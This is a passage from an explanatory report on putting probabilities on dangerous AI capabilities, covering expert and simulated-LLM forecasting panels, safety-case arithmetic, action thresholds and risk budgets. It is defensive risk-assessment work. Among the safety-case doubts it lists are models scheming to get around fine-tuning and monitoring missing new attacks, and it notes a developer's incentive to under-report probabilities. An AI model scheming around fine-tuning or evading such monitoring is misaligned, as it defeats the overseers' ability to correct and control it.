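METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion that the risk was very low. The negative verdict was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

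In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 participants thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. This result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the other 17 would have put the chance at 2% or 40%.

### How experts have done when someone could check

The Boston laboratory trial described earlier provides one check on expert estimates. Both groups did worse than the surveyed experts and forecasters had expected. The forecast implied that about nine people in the web group would finish the three core tasks, and five did, a difference that could be due to chance. It implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, and only four did, which is far too large a difference to be due to chance. The experts' main mistake was overestimating how much the models would help.

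Experts' benchmark forecasts have erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Experts may therefore underestimate how well models do on tests and overestimate how well novices do when using them. Two results can't establish a general pattern, but they are a reason not to correct all expert estimates in the same way. For example, doubling every estimate because of the benchmark finding would have made the laboratory forecasts worse.

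A developer could split the question, asking one group how a model will score and another how much a model with that score would help a novice. It could then compare each group's answers with past results of the same kind. It should be particularly wary when experts give a low probability that the next model will reach a certain score, because they seem to have underestimated such probabilities before.

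### A panel of language models

Human panels take time to assemble, and a different panel may give a different number. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the people with 50 simulated experts created from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. They assigned each expert one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each expert read a description of a possible event and estimated its probability. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points or more, the experts saw everyone's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds.

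They tested the panel on 100 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters on this set, even though the humans' last predictions could draw on months of additional news.

Good calibration alone doesn't show that the panel knew much. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers wouldn't help anyone tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. Barrett and colleagues attribute their panel's better calibration to its less extreme probabilities, which suggests that caution explains at least part of the result.

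Fifty copies of one model also share its training data and probably most of its mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, then by the formula above, the average of all fifty has 95% of the error of a single copy. The weighting used by Barrett and colleagues doesn't fix this, because it favored simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds. One that repeated 70% every time would get a lot of weight whether or not 70% was right. Disagreement within the panel may be more useful, since the panel tended to be wrong on questions where its answers varied more, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

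The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber template of Goemans and colleagues. Defeaters are doubts that would undermine a step in a safety case. The panel gave 71% to "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring", 67% to developers having an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to models scheming to get around fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 points.

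Anyone can rerun this panel and get nearly the same numbers, which is an advantage over a group of the developer's friends. But a panel can repeat the same error ten times. It also isn't clear what the 71% is a probability of, because no observation would settle whether risks "may" outpace monitoring.

Barrett and colleagues think a mix of human experts and models would work better, with the experts adding recent information and their knowledge of the field. The experts should probably write down their first estimates before they see the models' answers, for the same reason that they shouldn't see each other's.

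### Combining seven numbers into one

A panel, human or simulated, can also put a probability on each step of a safety case. The developer then has to combine these probabilities into a level of confidence in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues do this with Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety engineering researchers Bloomfield and Rushby.

Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The developer first shows that evidence supports the main claim through logically valid steps. Next it searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them. Finally it decides whether it can accept the doubts that remain. Until the developer has resolved a defeater or accepted it as a minor remaining doubt, the claim it affects counts as "unsupported", as does every claim above it. Probabilities are used only after the argument has passed this check, so even this numerical method starts with a yes/no verdict on the logic.

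The developer also has to ask how much its evidence raised the assessors' confidence. Suppose assessors are 90% confident in each of two claims, but before seeing any evidence they were 85% confident in the first and 30% confident in the second. The evidence raised their confidence by 5 percentage points for the first claim and 60 for the second. Barrett and colleagues describe measures based on the difference between confidence before and after the evidence, and on the ratio of the two, because a high final confidence may mostly reflect what people believed at the start.

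Their worked example is part of an argument that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the argument relies on the claim that the developer would detect a new AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues assign invented probabilities to the seven components of this claim.

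| Component | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects new attacks within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The evidence on monitoring is sound | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The developer updates its safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The evidence on updating is sound | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The evidence on shutdown is sound | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The three steps follow each other without delay | 0.8 | 0.2 |

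The argument works only if all seven components hold. If they are independent, the probability of that is the product of their probabilities, just as the chance of two heads from two coins is ½ × ½. This is the product rule:

P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

For the figures in the table, it gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2.

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from failure. The argument fails if at least one component fails. For two components A and B,

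P(A or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail).

Leaving out the last term can only make the right-hand side larger. The same holds for any number of components, so the probability that the argument fails is at most the sum of the doubts, and

P(all hold) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

The doubts in the table add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is −0.5. Barrett and colleagues round this up to 0 because a probability can't be negative.

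They list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the lower bound doesn't need it, because deriving it doesn't involve multiplying probabilities. The bound is exact when no two components can fail together. If all the failures happen in the same circumstances, the argument is as likely to hold as its weakest component, which has a probability of 0.6. An assessor who doesn't know how the components depend on each other can therefore say only that the probability is between 0 and 0.6.

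Barrett and colleagues also work backwards from a target of 95% confidence, with all seven components equally certain. The two rules require

Product: p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

Sum of doubts: p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929.

Both rules give about 99.3% for each component. They agree because the chance of two components failing together is tiny when each is very unlikely to fail. The researchers consider 99.3% extremely difficult to achieve for any of these components, and a full safety case would have many more than seven. With 70 components at 99% each, the product rule gives 49%, and the sum of doubts guarantees only 30%.

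Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using the numbers for comparisons. In the example, there is evidence that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks and that decision-makers fail to follow shutdown procedures under pressure. Barrett and colleagues assume that answering the doubt about detection would raise overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 0.20. This difference gives the developer a reason to work on detection first, even if nobody trusts the 0.17 figure itself.

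### Thorough arguments and shared causes

One objection to both rules is that they give a more careful argument a lower score. Suppose one team gives 80% to the claim that monitoring will work. A more careful team breaks the same claim into four assumptions and gives each 90%, and the product is only 66%.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond by letting assessors raise the result by a factor to reward small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are ad hoc and subjective, and make assessments harder to compare. They suggest limiting the adjustments in advance, or at least requiring a written justification.

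A better response may be to treat the mismatch as a warning. If the four assumptions are independent and each is 90% likely, 80% was too high for the whole claim. If 80% was right, each assumption should have been put at about 95%. The developer can ask the experts which figures they want to change, whereas adding an adjustment factor would hide the disagreement.

The assumption that every component is necessary is also too strict. If the developer detects an attack after two days instead of one, but updates its safety case in three days instead of five, it can still take the system offline within the week. Both rules would count the late detection as a failure.

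Independence is questionable for similar reasons. Barrett and colleagues note that the same people and the same budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. A Bayesian network can represent this. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the safety team is well funded. With good funding each of three tasks succeeds 95% of the time, and without it 50%. Each task then has an overall success rate of 81.5%, and the chance that all three succeed is

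Product rule: 0.815³ = 54%

Network: 0.7 × 0.95³ + 0.3 × 0.5³ = 64%

Sum of doubts: at least 1 − 3 × 0.185 = 44.5%.

The product rule is too pessimistic here because the tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Networks can also give some components more influence than others. But assessors must then estimate probabilities under each condition, which may be even harder to defend than the original seven. A related method, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets assessors leave some belief unassigned, so they can distinguish "I doubt it" from "I don't know". Barrett and colleagues recommend checking the logic separately before using either method.

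Confidence can rise when an argument has several separate lines of evidence, any one of which would be enough. A developer might watch for new attacks both in criminals' online chat groups and in reports from companies' security centres. If each source catches 60% of new attacks within a day and their misses are independent, the two together catch

1 − 0.4² = 84%.

The gain is smaller if the sources miss the same attacks. Suppose one attack in five is so well hidden that neither source would notice it, and each independently catches 75% of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%. Barrett and colleagues therefore look for "diverse" evidence, meaning that the second source's evidence would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who had already seen the first's.

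### What confidence in an inability argument says about the model

The product and sum-of-doubts rules give the probability that an argument holds. The probability that the model has the capability also depends on how likely the model is to have it if the argument fails, as in the earlier example of a developer with 95% confidence.

Suppose a developer is only 17% confident in an inability argument, but thinks a model of this size would have just a 5% chance of being dangerous if the argument failed. The probability that the model has the capability is then 0.83 × 0.05, or about 4%. This is low almost entirely because of the 5% estimate, which the argument doesn't support. A reader who sees only the 4% would think the safety case is much stronger than it is.

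Developers can avoid making that estimate by using the sum of doubts as an upper limit. The probability that the model has the capability can't exceed this sum, even if the model is certain to have the capability whenever the argument fails. Suppose assessors assign these probabilities to the ways an inability argument like the one by Goemans and colleagues could fail: 1% that the scoring was wrong, 2% that the developer overlooked an important way of causing harm, 3% that the exercises are poor stand-ins for real attacks, and 4% that testers failed to draw out the model's abilities. The developer can then state a probability of at most 10%, without assuming independence. In the seven-day example, where the doubts total 1.5, this method gives a limit of 100%, which is useless.

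The limit holds only if the list of doubts is complete. Barrett and colleagues warn that a developer building a safety case for its own system is likely to find the evidence it wants, and they recommend challengers inside and outside the company to look for flaws. If the challengers keep finding new flaws, the developer should add a doubt for those they haven't found yet. In the example above, adding 10% for unknown flaws would raise the limit from 10% to 20%.

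## Turning a probability into an action

A 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability is enough to justify safeguards that are easy to add, but it may not justify shelving the model for a year, even if that is the only remedy. To decide what to do, a developer has to weigh the probability and the harm that acting would prevent against the drawbacks of acting.

### The action threshold

Weather forecasters have a simple version of this comparison. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) imagine somebody who can pay C to avoid losing L in bad weather. That person should pay whenever the probability of bad weather is above C/L. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, the threshold is 10%. The loss can include human suffering if somebody puts a number on it.

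Safeguards on an AI model seldom prevent the whole loss, so the formula needs one more term. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, and L the expected loss if it does and the developer releases it unguarded. A measure costs C whether or not the model is capable, and averts a fraction e of the loss. The expected costs are

without the measure: pL

with the measure: C + p(1 − e)L.

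The measure is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which means

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the same formula for medical treatment, with the harm of the treatment in place of C. It also multiplies that harm by a weight for how much the patient minds it compared with the illness.

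Take an invented example. A capable, unguarded model would cause an expected loss of 1,000. Safeguards cost 50 and avert 80% of the loss, so they pay above

50/(0.8 × 1,000) = 6.25%.

Delaying the release costs 200 and averts everything. Compared with doing nothing, delay pays above 20%. But the developer could also use the safeguards, and at 20% they would cost only 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 90 in expectation. Delay beats them only if the extra 150 it costs is less than the loss they let through:

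p > (200 − 50)/(0.2 × 1,000) = 75%.

L already accounts for the chance that nobody misuses the model, so a developer that used the probability of a catastrophe for p would count that chance twice. With the earlier figures for model B (40% for the capability, 1 in 25,000 for a catastrophe), this mistake would cut the calculated expected loss from an unguarded release from 400 to 0.04. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of similar double counting in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event that the treatment is supposed to prevent.

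### Which input matters most

| Change to the example | Safeguards pay above | Delay pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 75% |
| Safeguards cost 100 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Safeguards avert 60% | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| Safeguards avert 90% | 5.6% | never |
| Delay costs 100 | 6.25% | 25% |
| Loss is 500 | 12.5% | never |
| Loss is 10,000 | 0.6% | 7.5% |

How well the safeguards work matters little in deciding whether to add them, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether to delay the release. A developer that finds a gap in its classifiers may have to reconsider the release even though its view of the model's capabilities hasn't changed.

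The loss matters most in practice, because people can disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. If L could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the threshold for safeguards could be anywhere from 62.5% to 0.6%, and a probability of 20% could be above or below it. Months of testing to narrow that 20% to between 17% and 23% wouldn't settle which. This is a serious objection to putting most of the effort into the probability, but it isn't a reason to prefer verdicts, because a developer that acts on a verdict has also assumed something about the loss.

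The best action also depends on whose losses are counted. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) presents a system of green, yellow, amber and red warnings for heavy rain in the English county of Devon. The system assigns a loss to each combination of warning and weather, then issues the warning with the lowest expected loss. One version uses the losses of an ordinary user, and another uses those of a forecaster who worries about looking foolish. A red warning on a nearly dry day is a loss of 25 points for the user and 70 for the forecaster. Given the same probabilities, the user's version issues red warnings for the three wettest of eight kinds of forecast, while the forecaster's version never issues one.

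The loss tables were hypothetical. But the UK Met Office's automated tool for first-guess warnings behaved much like the forecaster's system, and it produced only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

An AI developer is in the forecaster's position, because it pays for the safeguards and the delay while other people would suffer most of the harm. If it counted only a tenth of the loss in the example, its threshold for safeguards would rise from 6.25% to 62.5%. It could then report the probability honestly and still leave out safeguards that the full loss would justify.

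### Reading "unlikely, but we cannot rule it out"

A developer that thinks a model probably lacks a capability, but adds safeguards because it can't rule the capability out, must have a low action threshold. Readers can't tell from the phrase "can't rule out" how low that threshold is. Suppose the safeguards again cost 50 and avert 80% of the loss. If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability, adding them makes sense for any loss above about 210. If it thinks the chance is 2%, the loss has to be above 3,125. The developer would publish the same sentence in both cases, even though they imply very different opinions about how dangerous the capability is.

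Doctors often treat patients for illnesses they probably don't have, and they can state the probability below which they wouldn't treat. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter on medical decision-making, considers patients who may have a blood clot in the lung but are allergic to the dye needed for the definitive test. Many physicians would start blood thinners if the probability of a clot were only 5% to 10%. For suspected tuberculosis, *Rational decision making in medicine* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale, 2017) cites an estimate that the benefit of treating a sick patient is about 36 times the harm of treating a healthy one. That puts the threshold for treatment at 1/(1 + 36), or 2.7%. Another doctor can dispute that figure, which she couldn't do if she were told only that tuberculosis can't be ruled out.

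Readers can't recover the probability from the developer's action either, unless they know the developer's values. *Evidence and Value Freedom*, an essay in the philosophy of science, argues that when a physician prescribes a drug, the drug's safety and the patients' good go together only if the physician is well meaning and a good judge of drugs. With a malevolent physician, the two might even diverge. Similarly, releasing a model without extra safeguards is evidence that the developer thinks it is safe if the developer is careful, but much weaker evidence if the developer is careless.

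### Probability bands and warning levels

With more than two measures available, a developer can work out in advance which one to use at each probability. Moving from measure a to a stronger measure b pays when

p > (C_b − C_a)/((e_b − e_a)L).

Add close monitoring of users to the example, at a cost of 5, and suppose that it averts 30% of the loss. The best choices are then:

| Probability that the model is capable | Measure |
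|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Ordinary release |
| 1.7% to 9% | Close monitoring |
| 9% to 75% | Full safeguards |
| Above 75% | Delay |

The threshold for full safeguards rises from 6.25% to 9% because monitoring already averts part of the loss. In the earlier example, a model with a 20% prior ended up at 67% if it passed a hard test and 28% if it passed an easy one. Both are above 9%, so full safeguards are still the right action. If the model failed either test, its probability fell to between 3% and 5%, where monitoring is the right action.

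A small mistake in the probability does little damage near the boundary between monitoring and full safeguards, because the two measures have almost the same expected cost there. At a true probability of 8%, the expected cost is 61 for monitoring and 66 for full safeguards. The boundary still looks arbitrary, since a model at 8.9% gets monitoring and one at 9.1% gets the full safeguards. The more serious worry is that a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to report 8%.

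Setting the bands beforehand also means the developer doesn't have to improvise. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that the temporary loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable model showed how little is in place for making such decisions deliberately. SecureBio expects improvising to be far more dangerous with biology than with hacking, because biological capabilities are harder to observe and measure.

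Developers can also grade their response by adding intermediate warning levels. Under one proposal for biological risk, they would keep thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and commit to stronger protections when a model reaches certain levels between them. Each level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how quickly participants in an uplift trial finish or how often a person has to correct the model.

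The argument for these warning levels starts from an uneven burden of proof. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build and use a real weapon. A developer needs evidence for nearly every step of the process to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't if the evidence for a single step is missing or doubtful. Partial evidence therefore tends to lead to a verdict of "not crossed", even when everybody acts in good faith. With warning levels, partial evidence would be enough to require a response, and the developer would have to justify not responding.

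With probability bands, a missing step lowers the probability but doesn't automatically return the model to "not crossed". Warning levels have the advantage that outsiders can check them, for example by finding out whether trial participants finished in half the time. Outsiders have no way to confirm that the probability is 9%.

The proposal doesn't set the exact speedups that should cause alarm, but the bands can help to choose them. Suppose that 60% of capable models and 15% of incapable ones would halve the time participants need. For a model with a 20% prior, halving the time raises the probability that it is capable to 50%, well inside the band for full safeguards. The developer could publish "halves the time" as the trigger and give the 50% as the reason.

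### When another test is worth the wait

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its core biosafety threshold as the point where a model's abilities may require further assessment, stronger safeguards, or both. The choice depends largely on whether further assessment could change what the developer does. In a medical example, a patient with typical chest pain has a 90% chance of heart disease. A positive exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a negative one would lower it to 76%. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* points out that most doctors would begin treatment even at 76%.

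A test's value is the expected reduction in loss from being able to change course after seeing the result. In the earlier example with only safeguards and delay, the developer could use the hard test, which 80% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones pass. At a prior of 20%, the developer would add safeguards without a test, and would still add them if the model passed. If the model fails, which happens 76% of the time, the probability drops to 5% and the developer can leave the safeguards off. The average loss is then 53 without safeguards, compared with 61 with them, so the test is worth 0.76 × 8, or about 6.

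| Prior | After a pass | After a fail | What the test could change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% | A pass adds safeguards | 7 |
| 10% | 47% | 2% | A fail removes safeguards | 26 |
| 20% | 67% | 5% | A fail removes safeguards | 6 |
| 25% | 73% | 7% | Nothing | 0 |
| 40% | 84% | 13% | A pass leads to delay | 7 |

If the probability starts at 25%, the test could move it to 73% or to 7%. Safeguards are the best choice at both, so the test has no value for this decision. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026), which is about AI systems deciding whether to revise a plan, proves that information has no value if the same action is best whatever the result, and that more uncertainty doesn't by itself make information more valuable.

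If waiting for the result adds a loss of 5, the test is worth running when the probability that the model has the capability is between about 1.7% and 20%. Below that range the developer should release the model as it is, and just above it the developer should add safeguards without waiting. These three zones correspond to those in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which doctors should withhold treatment, test, or treat without testing. The developer can also delay release, so testing is worthwhile in a second range, from about 36% to 90%, where the result could determine whether to delay.

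The most informative test for a capability isn't always the best one for the decision. At a prior of 20%, the easy test is worth 8.5 and the hard test only 6. The developer already plans to add safeguards, so a test helps only if its result could show that they aren't needed. Failing the easy test is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than failing the hard test.

Turning a score into a pass or a fail can also make a useful test look useless. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that doctors who treat a graded result as a yes or no will test too little. The same thing happens in the row for 25%. Suppose that some of the fails are very low scores, which 5% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones would get. A very low score lowers the probability to 3%, so the developer can drop the safeguards. Using the graded score therefore raises the test's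 value from zero to about 13.

Calculations like these support the advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* to identify the decision before designing the test. But they don't account for other uses of the result, which may improve the prior for the next model or help persuade a government even if it changes nothing for this one. They also leave out that the developer doesn't always have to wait, since it can release the model with safeguards and remove them later if the test finds no dangerous capability. Adding safeguards after release would not undo misuse that had already happened.

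### Who should choose the threshold

The people who test a model may not be the right people to decide how much risk to accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that anybody who gives a verdict has already made that decision. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison takes more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wanted to know what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

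If Rudner is right, an evaluator who reports "not reached" has chosen an action threshold on behalf of everyone who relies on the report.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if scientists can't accept a hypothesis without weighing the consequences of error, they shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because those consequences differ from one user to the next. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, and a physician wants it for a child while a vet wants it for a pet monkey. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the stricter standard to both would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to give both users the same probability and let each decide.

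Weather forecasts provide some evidence for Jeffrey's side. Palmer and Richardson compared a single yes/no forecast of rain with an ensemble, which is a set of many forecasts whose spread gives a probability. The single forecast was useless to people whose protection was very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss they faced from rain, who would have done better relying on how often it usually rains. The ensemble was worth more than the single forecast to every kind of user. Part of this advantage probably came from the ensemble's extra information rather than from stating a probability, because the ensemble was still worth more in the medium range after forecasters attached probabilities to the single forecast based on its usual errors.

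Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's proposal and thought it failed. In his view, a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including that one, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a probability for them.

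Rudner's point does apply to capability estimates. Assessors have to choose a prior, and decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities and when to stop. An assessor who dreads a missed danger may make different choices from one who dreads a false alarm. But these choices usually do less harm when the assessor reports a probability than when they report a verdict. The developer in the example adds safeguards whether the assessor reports 15% or 25%. If the assessor reports 7% when the true figure is 6%, the developer adds safeguards it didn't quite need, at an expected cost of 62 instead of 60. If the assessor reports "not reached" for a model at 40%, the developer adds no safeguards, at an expected cost of 400 instead of 130.

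Jeffrey also considered the case where nobody can defend any probability. For this case, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst-case losses are 1,000 for an ordinary release, 250 for a release with safeguards and 200 for delay. A developer following the rule would delay even a model that is almost certainly harmless. Jeffrey thought this far too cautious as a general policy, though he granted that maximum caution is sometimes wise and that he couldn't specify when. With these losses, a developer that says it can't estimate the probability but releases the model with safeguards is still relying on a rough probability.

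More recently, Economou and colleagues suggested a service that would give users the freedom Jeffrey wanted for them without making them do the arithmetic. Each user would enter their own losses once and then receive warnings based on those losses and the same published probabilities. They also want agencies that issue warnings to publish the losses they assume, so that people can criticise those assumptions. A developer could likewise publish its estimates of C, e and L.

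Leaving the choice to the developer's executives would not quite follow Jeffrey's model, because his physician acts for the child, while executives profit from releasing the product. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think regulators have the most legitimacy to define how much risk is acceptable. Whoever defines it has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of precautions should count and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues also think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to determine a decision alone. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and treat risk estimates as one consideration among several.

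### If the action is yes or no anyway

A skater who is 80% sure that the ice will hold can't go 80% of the way onto it. Jeffrey uses this example to show that people often can't match their commitment to their confidence. A developer with a finished model may face the same problem, because the developer has to either release the model or not, even though the evidence comes in degrees. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale describe the threshold as the link between the evidence and the decision.

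For a single decision with settled costs, a verdict can be as good as a probability. Take models A and B from the beginning, at 2% and 40%, and suppose the developer can only add the safeguards or leave them off. If "reached" means "more likely than not", neither model gets safeguards, and the expected cost is 20 + 400 = 420. If it means "above 6.25%", only B gets them, and the expected cost falls to 20 + 130 = 150. Moving the threshold accounts for all of that improvement, and publishing both probabilities couldn't lower the expected cost any further.

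A stated probability is useful when other parts of the decision change. If the cost of the safeguards falls from 50 to 10, the threshold falls to 1.25%. A developer that recorded 2% for model A can see that the model should now have safeguards, while one that recorded only "not reached" has to go back to the evidence. A hospital or a government may have a much lower threshold than the developer, and can compare the same probability with it. Models at 7% and 60% would both get safeguards, but a cheap test that might rule out the capability is probably worth running only for the model at 7%.

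A developer that wants to keep its verdicts could supply part of this information by publishing the probability threshold alongside each verdict. If it wrote "Not reached, meaning below 6%", a government with a threshold of 10% would at least know that it can rely on the verdict, and one with a threshold of 1% would know that it can't.

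## Counting the probability against a risk budget

A developer that weighs costs and benefits one model at a time can make a sensible decision about each model and still expose the public to too much risk overall. One way to prevent this is to limit the total with a risk budget, which applies a risk threshold (a cap on the likelihood and severity of harm) over a period, usually a year, and divides it among models, hazards or companies. A developer needs a probability to compare a model with either a risk threshold or a risk budget.

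### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Koessler and colleagues collected examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries, including UK nuclear power, require operators to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. This rule, called ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), supplements a fixed upper limit with a cost comparison like the one behind an action threshold.

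Nobody can show that an aircraft meets the aviation limit by flying it. By the 3/n rule used earlier for failed attempts, it would take about three billion hours without an accident, or one plane in the air for 340,000 years. Engineers can instead calculate the figure from parts they can test, using a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Suppose a plane crashes only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. The accident rate is then

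1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

But if lightning disables all three systems once in a million hours, the true failure rate is about a thousand times the limit. The calculation's accuracy therefore depends on how completely the engineers have listed the shared causes of failure.

The usual procedure is to estimate the risk, compare it with the limit, add safety measures if the risk is too high, and estimate again. Koessler and colleagues think this is much harder for AI, because there are few past incidents to learn from and nobody understands well why the systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

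Other industries have no common risk limit that AI developers could copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have taken their limits from another industry or country, and few have worked out systematically how much risk the benefits justify. One exception is the maritime industry, which derived an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, using company revenues to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenues may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

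### A budget of 1 in 10,000

The figures in this example are all invented. A government allows a developer's models to add a total of 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. (This is a generous budget. UK regulators consider the same probability unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances.) The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. If the model does have it, releasing it with safeguards adds a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000, and releasing it without them adds 5 in 1,000. The expected additions are

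with safeguards: 0.10 × 5/10,000 = 0.5/10,000

without safeguards: 0.10 × 5/1,000 = 5/10,000.

With safeguards, the model uses half the budget. Without them, it uses five times the budget.

A developer that counted only its verdict would get neither answer. If it reported "not reached", it would enter zero in both cases and have no reason under the budget to add the safeguards. It could release twenty such models without using any of the budget. If it reported "reached" to be cautious and treated the capability as certain, it would enter 5 in 10,000 even with the safeguards, and would have to hold back a model that is well within the budget.

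A developer could keep its verdicts and still use a risk budget if it published the probability behind them. If "not reached" means "below 6%", it can count every such model as though the probability were 6%. With safeguards, each would then use up to 0.3 in 10,000. This never undercounts the risk, provided the developer reports the 6% honestly, but it overstates the risk of a model at 1% by a factor of six. The budget would then fit three models at 1%, instead of the twenty it would fit if they were counted at 1%.

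Dividing the budget by the risk that a capable model would add gives the highest acceptable probability for a single model. In the example, this is 20% with safeguards and 2% without them. Model A, introduced at the beginning, has a probability of 2% and would use the entire budget without safeguards. Model B, at 40%, would use twice the budget even with them.

A developer may need to do more even when its model is within the budget. If another safeguard would halve the remaining risk with almost no expense or effort, the developer should add it. But a model that exceeds the budget may have benefits that justify an exception. Whoever sets the budget has to decide beforehand whether to allow these exceptions, because a developer can nearly always find a benefit afterwards.

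### Deciding by capability anyway

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself. Risk thresholds also let a company compare hazards in the same unit. Without one, a company could set a hacking threshold that allows ten times as much added risk as its biology threshold, and nobody would notice. And a company that sets its acceptable level of risk in advance can't choose a level afterward to fit the estimate.

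The company can still adjust the estimate. A fixed limit gives it more reason to do so, and a risk estimate involves enough judgement that the adjustment could go unnoticed. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to ask separate assessors about separate steps. For a biological attack, one group would estimate how much the model helps with acquiring the agent, another how much it helps with releasing it, and so on. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the total below the limit.

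Since they don't trust risk estimates to settle a decision, they advise companies to use risk thresholds mostly to set capability thresholds. Suppose a company's risk model implies that, under ordinary safeguards, an AI model that doubles novices' success rate adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the annual risk, and one that triples it adds 2 in 10,000. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, the company would set its capability threshold somewhere between a doubling and a tripling. Its testers would then only have to measure how much each new model helps novices, not estimate how many people want to attempt an attack.

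This lets the company make its hardest estimates before a particular release depends on them. But any mistake in those estimates carries over into the threshold, where readers of a later verdict can't see it. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a threshold that is too high according to the risk model, for example if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the risk model.

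The objection that estimates are unreliable applies less to the probability of a capability than to the calculated risk. The developer in the example multiplied a 10% probability of the capability by 5 in 10,000. Tests and uplift trials provide some evidence for the 10%. The 5 in 10,000 depends on how many attackers there are, how competent they are and whether they would get past the safeguards, and tests of the model provide little evidence about most of these factors. A developer could reasonably publish the 10% but refuse to publish the product.

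### Several models, one doubt

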